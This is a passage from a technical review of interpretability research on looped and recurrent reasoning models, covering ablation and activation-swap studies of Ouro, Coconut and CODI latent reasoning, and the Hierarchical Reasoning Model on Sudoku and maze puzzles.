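A model trained with a fixed number of loops can still settle. Huang and colleagues trained two models with five loops each, computing gradients through all five loops for one and only the last two for the other. Running the five-loop-gradient model for 64 loops raised its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by over 25%, and storing only the final keys and values raised it by 21%. For the two-loop-gradient model, the increases were at most 2% and 3%. How gradients are computed therefore also matters to the disagreement between the two camps.

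### When removing a part breaks the model

In October 2026, Viakhirev and colleagues examined another supposed condition for stable looping: normalising the state at the end of every loop, as Ouro does. They removed this step from all of Ouro's loops except the last, so the output layer still received a normalised state.

After its usual four loops, the larger Ouro model evaluated logical circuits with 64.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the normalisation, its accuracy was zero because it no longer answered with either of the two allowed words. The length of the state stayed within about twice its value after one loop, although earlier theories predicted that it would grow out of control.

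Viakhirev and colleagues trained small models from scratch with and without normalisation, 16 times each on two tasks. The models without it were never worse, and did better when run for more loops than in training. The released model fails without normalisation because its weights have adapted to a normalised state, so its failure does not show that looping requires normalisation. The same caution applies to any ablation in a loop, since later passes receive states that training did not prepare them for.

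Changing the order of layers can have a similar effect. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, compared four models with 24 layer applications each:

- an ordinary model with 24 separate layers;
- a depth-grown model, which starts shallow and gains layers during training by duplicating middle ones, after which every copy learns separately;
- a fully looped model, which applies four layers six times;
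- a middle-looped model, which applies four layers four times between four separate opening layers and four separate closing ones.

They then swapped layers in the middle of each network. A single swap harmed the fully looped model much more than the other three, both in completing text and in tracking the values of variables. Swapping layers changes the order of the mechanisms without copying values between inputs, so it measures how much a model depends on its exact sequence of steps.

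The separate opening and closing layers may explain the difference. In a fully looped model, the same few layers must encode the text, process it and prepare the answer. Blayney and colleagues observed in Ouro that the early layers of each later loop convert the state from a nearly finished prediction back into a form for further processing. Reordering the loop could disrupt this. But the middle-looped model has three times as many distinct layers as the fully looped one, which could also make it more robust.

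The depth-grown model behaves partly like a loop, although its layers are all separate. Kapl and colleagues found that repeating a block of four middle layers at run time as much as doubled the model's accuracy at copying words, even though it had not been trained to loop. The ordinary model rarely benefited from this.

### Models that feed their thoughts back as inputs

Coconut and CODI put the loop in a different place. After reading a question, such a model runs through all its layers, takes the hidden state from the last layer, and uses it as the next input where a word would normally go:

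input at latent step k = last-layer state at the position before it.

After a fixed number of these latent steps, the model writes its answer. Coconut trains the model by gradually replacing written reasoning with latent steps. CODI trains it by matching some of its hidden states to those of a model that writes out its reasoning. Through attention, a latent step can depend on all previous steps, not just the most recent one.

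Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, treat the latent steps as variables in a causal model:

H(t) = f_t( H(1), …, H(t−1), question ),

answer = g( H(1), …, H(T), question ).

The researchers built Coconut and CODI models on three language models with up to 4 billion parameters, using six latent steps. They first set one step to zero, let the model recompute everything after it, and counted how often the answer changed. On GSM8K, several models changed 10–20% of their answers or more, while on questions about everyday knowledge most changed less than 10%. The middle steps often mattered most. Coconut was generally more sensitive than CODI, and models built on stronger language models were less sensitive.

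Li and colleagues next measured how much zeroing step t changed the model's prediction of the right answer when they stopped the model at a later step s. In ordinary models that wrote out their reasoning, each step mainly influenced the next one. In the latent models, many effects skipped intermediate steps, and in Coconut they often ran directly from an early step to the last. An algorithm that passes one value along a chain would therefore be a poor high-level model, at least for these versions of Coconut. The comparison with written reasoning is inexact because a written step covers several words, and Li and colleagues represented it by the state at the last word only.

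They also asked when the models commit to an answer, using yes-or-no questions on which repeated runs gave both answers. Scoring the two answers directly suggested that the models commit early. A separate probing prompt showed continued support for both answers until a sharp drop at the last step. The conclusion again depends on the decoder, and neither readout shows whether the model uses the support for the losing answer.

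As with other ablations, some answers may have changed because the ablation put the model in an unnatural state, not because information was lost. Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, instead removed latent vectors from Coconut-style models. Removing all of them changed 10.7% of answers, and keeping only the first vector changed 8.7%. Almost nine in ten answers therefore stayed the same without any latent vectors, although the researchers call the early ones critical.

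Their transplant experiment, which copied the entire latent sequence from one problem into another, is closer to an interchange intervention. If the sequence contained the source's reasoning, the model should often have switched to the source's answer, or at least changed its own. Only 2.5% of answers changed, compared with 95% when they transplanted written reasoning. They emphasise that the latent transplants moved the model towards the source's answer in 48.3% of cases, against 30.0% for written reasoning. If that figure counts shifts of any size, random shifts would give about the same result. The experiment is better evidence that these models rely mainly on the question than that latent sequences are transferable plans.

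Turning an early latent vector slightly towards the correct answer still changed 21.5% of outputs, and a small step along the gradient changed 24.1%. But both edits use the answer the experimenter wants, so they show that the vectors can influence the output, but not what the vectors normally contain.

*Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) applies activation patching more selectively, at one layer and one position at a time, including the latent positions. This can locate information that the answer depends on, but testing for a particular algorithm would also require swaps that should produce a third answer, different from the answers to both original inputs.

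Some apparent signs of reasoning may not come from the feedback. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) includes a control model that has the same latent positions and training schedule as Coconut but fills those positions with learned vectors instead of fed-back states. Any pattern that also appears in the control doesn't need the loop. The paper concludes that models use their latent thoughts to varying degrees, and that these thoughts influence the answer mainly through a few directions of the hidden state.

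## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model and its two coupled modules

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) carries two states from loop to loop, unlike the looped transformers described so far, which carry one. Each state helps to compute the other, as in the example of two coupled units. In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) built HRM from a fast low-level module, L, and a slow high-level module, H, by analogy with brain areas that work at different speeds. They intended H for abstract planning and L for detailed computation.

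Each module is a four-layer transformer whose state has 512 numbers for every square of a puzzle grid. The whole model has 27 million parameters. With about 1,000 training puzzles per task, it solved 55% of Sudoku-Extreme, a set of very hard Sudokus, and 74.5% of Maze-Hard, where the task is to find the shortest route through a 30-by-30 maze. The language models that Wang and colleagues tested in 2025 solved no puzzles in either set.

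### One segment of updates

If x is the embedded puzzle, the two rules are

L ← f_L(L + H + x)

H ← f_H(H + L).

L updates twice and then H updates once, which makes one cycle. Two cycles make a segment:

```
cycle 1:  L1 = f_L(L0 + H0 + x)
          L2 = f_L(L1 + H0 + x)
          H1 = f_H(H0 + L2)

cycle 2:  L3 = f_L(L2 + H1 + x)
          L4 = f_L(L3 + H1 + x)
          H2 = f_H(H1 + L4)  →  answer
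```

The next segment starts from L4 and H2, and the model runs up to 16 segments.

Wang and colleagues count each L update as one time step and place each H update in the same step as the L update just before it. L therefore influences H within the same step, but only at every second step. H always influences L with a one-step delay, and both L updates in a cycle use the same value of H. Because the influence of H on L is delayed, the unrolled diagram has no loop. Only L receives the puzzle directly, so H gets it through L, and the model reads its answer only from H.

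Published descriptions differ on details that would change the result of a swap. *Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) gives a rule in which H receives L's value from the previous step. Under that rule, a change to L2 would not affect H1, but HRM's pseudocode passes H the new value. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (Ren and Liu, 2026) describes L as being reset in every segment, which would make H the only memory between segments, whereas Wang and colleagues carry both states over. *Mimir* (2026), a language model with the same two-module design, also carries L over from one cycle to the next, although its text enters only as H's starting state.

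### Swapping one module, holding it, or swapping both

No study has compared these three interventions on HRM, so what follows is reasoning from the update rules. Replace each state with a single number and each transformer with an average:

L ← (L + H + x)/3 and H ← (H + L)/2.

For any input x, both numbers settle at x. Let the base input be 0 and the source input be 18, and let both runs settle before the swap.

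| Copied from source | H after one cycle | H after two cycles | H eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| L, once | 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| H, once | 13 | 9.83 | 0 |
| Both, once | 14 | 10.67 | 0 |
| L, held | 9 | 13.5 | 18 |
| H, held | 18 | 18 | 18 |

Copying L once barely affects H, because L updates twice before H reads it. If we copy both states, H falls from 18 to 14 in the first cycle because the base input keeps entering through L. If we copy only H, it falls to 13, and the extra drop of 1 comes from the old value still in L. Comparing the two results separates the effect of L's old value from the effect of the input, which copying H alone mixes together.

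The held swaps succeed largely regardless of what the modules store. Holding L stops H from receiving information about the base puzzle, so H drifts to the source's value even if L only relays the input. Holding H to the end guarantees that the model outputs the source's answer, because it reads the answer from H. An experimenter who holds H should therefore release it some cycles before the end or measure the effect on L instead.

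In HRM, copying both states between segments is equivalent to running the source puzzle and switching to the base puzzle halfway. This tests whether the stored state or the re-entering puzzle determines the answer, but it doesn't reveal the role of either module. The toy example has only one resting point, whereas HRM can have several for the same puzzle, so the effect of a one-time swap may not fade in HRM.

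### Interventions on Sudokus and mazes

*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) reports the most detailed interventions so far. Rodrigues and Kang ran the released networks for all 16 segments (steps 0 to 15) and changed one module's state at a time. They set it to zero, froze it at its current value, or replaced it once with the state from another puzzle at the same step. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct squares for Sudoku (normally about 80%) and the share of valid routes from start to goal for mazes (normally 92–94%).

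| Intervention | Sudoku, H | Sudoku, L | Maze, H | Maze, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero at step 12 | −13.0 | −0.3 | −2.5 | −0.5 |
| Zero at every step | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Freeze from step 4 on | −2.0 | +0.2 | +0.7 | +0.1 |
| Other puzzle's state at step 4 | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |
| Other puzzle's state at step 15 | −66.7 | −0.1 | −26 | −43 to −56 |

On Sudoku, swapping in a foreign L does almost no harm, while swapping in a foreign H ruins the answer. In mazes at step 4, the effects are reversed. Rodrigues and Kang conclude that H carries the evolving solution in Sudoku and that L carries the intermediate route in mazes. In each task, one swap does little harm because the unswapped module, together with the puzzle, can restore the swapped one. The labels "planner" and "worker" therefore don't reliably describe what the modules do.

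The effect of intervening on L in Sudoku also depends heavily on how long the intervention lasts. Setting L's state to zero at any single tested step lowered the share of correct squares by at most 1 point, but doing so at every step lowered it by 19.3 points, to about 62%. A transformer without a loop achieved roughly the same accuracy in the same study. As with other ablations, some of the damage may come from the unnatural state, since HRM never produces a state of zeros itself.

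Freezing H is less informative than it seems. The answer comes from H, so a run with H frozen at step 4 gives the answer the model had at step 4. Freezing L is more informative, because H kept improving its Sudoku answers while L stayed constant, which may mean that L mainly supplies the clues by then.

The foreign states come closest to an interchange intervention, but Rodrigues and Kang measured how much these states damaged the original answer, not whether the output matched a predicted one. In mazes, an invalid route could be the other maze's route or a meaningless mixture. The Sudoku results suggest that the model may have switched towards the other puzzle's solution. A foreign H at step 15 left 11.6% of squares correct, close to the one in nine that would match between two unrelated solved grids, and in one example even some of the printed clues changed. However, Rodrigues and Kang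 don't report how many squares matched the other puzzle's solution.

HRM is described as refining a solution while taking the constraints into account. If the high-level causal model is "compare the current grid with the clues and correct it", then after a grid from another puzzle is inserted at step 4, HRM should correct it over the remaining segments. It did not, even though the L module received the clues again at every update. Either HRM corrects only grids that are already roughly right, or the mismatch between the two modules' states disrupted the correction. Swapping both modules' states would help distinguish these explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

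### Features that probes can read

Rodrigues and Kang also trained linear probes on both modules. At the last step of Sudoku, the probes classified whether a digit broke the row, column or box rule with 87–88% accuracy, and whether a square was correct with 82–83%. Accuracy was nearly the same for L and H, despite their different effects under swapping. For mazes, the probes decoded properties such as whether the predicted route was valid and whether it connected start and goal. Removing each probe's direction from the state changed the answers about as little as removing a random direction.

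That result doesn't show that the network doesn't use information about rule violations. Probes for the same Sudoku property, trained from different random seeds, had directions with a cosine similarity of only about 0.71, so the state probably holds this information along more than one direction. Removing one direction could leave enough information for the network to use. A DAS search for a subspace that transfers a predicted violation from one run to another would be a stronger test.

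Rodrigues and Kang next used sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a state as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, and removing 50 random ones lowered it by 3.4. The two removals also had about equal effects on mazes and on ARC-AGI-2, a collection of grid puzzles with varying rules. Rodrigues and Kang infer that the computation is spread over the whole state. The measure seems unstable, though, because removing only 32 features from the Sudoku network lowered accuracy by about 12 points. They acknowledge that activity may be the wrong way to rank features.

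### The fixed-point assumption

HRM's training method computes gradients through only the last update of each module, which Wang and colleagues justify by assuming that the states have reached a fixed point. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) objects that the gradient step begins after only four updates, and that H was still clearly changing even in Wang and colleagues' longer demonstration run.

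Ren and Liu tested the assumption by examining the model's answers. On hard Sudokus, HRM kept a correct answer once it had found one. They then gave it almost finished grids, with only one row or one square missing. It found and kept the right answer on only about 75% of these, often finding it early and then changing it to a wrong one. It never solved some puzzles with one empty square. Adding partly solved puzzles to the training set removed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%.

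An equilibrium model of the original HRM would therefore fail on some of the easiest inputs. Training can make an equilibrium description more accurate. In *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026) added penalties that push the state towards a stable equilibrium. Their redesigned model reached 93.7% on Sudoku-Extreme with 5 million parameters.

### Guessing or refining

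Ren and Liu base their main argument on how HRM's error changes on individual puzzles. Averaged over many puzzles, the error falls smoothly from segment to segment. On a single puzzle, it usually drops a little, stays level for many segments, and then falls to zero almost at once. They sorted the state's paths into four kinds: quick success, success after lingering near a wrong resting point, endless wandering, and settling at a wrong resting point.

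In one example, Ren and Liu started the model from many points on a plane through a correct and an incorrect resting point. The state moved to whichever resting point was closer. It reached the solution in one or two segments if it started nearer the correct one, and otherwise stayed trapped for a long time or forever. The incorrect grid broke few Sudoku rules, and along the straight line from the incorrect point to the correct one, the number of violations rose slightly before falling to zero. Ren and Liu conclude that HRM guesses a resting point instead of working towards the answer.

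Ren and Liu improved accuracy by having the model make more guesses. They relabelled the digits to make nine equivalent versions of each puzzle, ran ten checkpoints from the same training run, and took a majority vote among the runs that halted. This raised accuracy from 55.0% to 85.4%, and to 96.9% when combined with the easier training puzzles. On Maze-Hard, voting raised accuracy from 74.5% to 93.3%.

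Rodrigues and Kang's claim of gradual refinement seems to contradict this, but most of their evidence is averages. If ten puzzles each jump from 60% to 100% correct squares at ten different segments, the average rises by 4 points per segment. Their transplants within a puzzle have the same limitation. Moving H from a later step to step 2 improved accuracy by 0.6 to 0.8 points, which would also happen if a few puzzles had made their jump between those steps.

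In both studies, successful Sudoku runs settle. In Rodrigues and Kang's solved puzzles, the change in H per segment shrank from about 3.0 to 0.09. In their failed puzzles, H kept changing, which fits the wandering failures Ren and Liu describe better than the failures that settle at a wrong point, though the average could hide some runs that settled. Both studies also found mazes simpler than Sudoku. The share of valid routes rose from 24.7% after the first segment to 88.7% after the second and levelled off near 93%.

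Calling this "guessing" still goes further than the evidence. A backtracking search would also show a long plateau followed by a sudden finish, and would also benefit from restarts. Wang and colleagues compared HRM's intermediate Sudoku grids to such a search. The few rule violations at the wrong resting point suggest a local search that gets stuck, rather than blind guessing or steady refinement. Neither study tested for hidden progress, which one could do by slightly disturbing the state late in a plateau. If the plateau had prepared the solution, the jump should still come soon, whereas a fresh guess should take as long as before.

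### Whether the two modules matter

Most comparisons find that HRM's accuracy doesn't depend on having two modules. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that an ordinary transformer of the same size, trained in the same pipeline, came within about 5 points of HRM on ARC-AGI-1. Using two segments instead of one added 13 points, and eight segments doubled the score. Ge and colleagues removed H, doubled the layers in L, and got similar Sudoku results in less than half the time. In Rodrigues and Kang's comparison, a looped transformer with a single state did slightly better than HRM at solving whole Sudokus.

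The strongest evidence for two states comes from the Tiny Recursive Model, Jolicoeur-Martineau's simplification of HRM. It uses the same small network for both updates, with H as the current answer and L as working memory. It solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme puzzles with both states and 71.9% with one. Using separate networks for the two updates lowered the score to 82.4%, so the benefit came from having two states, not from specialised modules.

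Even that benefit may come from the difference in speed. In *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*, Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) merged the two states into one. Some channels of the merged state change quickly and others average over many updates, and the answer is read only from the slow ones. This model beat the two-state version by 3.8 points on Sudoku-Extreme with the same number of parameters and amount of computation.

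There is also little evidence that H acts as a global planner. Miyanishi and Morimura (2026), in *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, added noise to one square's state and measured how much of the resulting change stayed nearby. In HRM on Sudoku, 37% of the change stayed within the same 3 × 3 box for both modules, compared with 11% expected by chance. Effects on the rest of the grid built up over repeated cycles.
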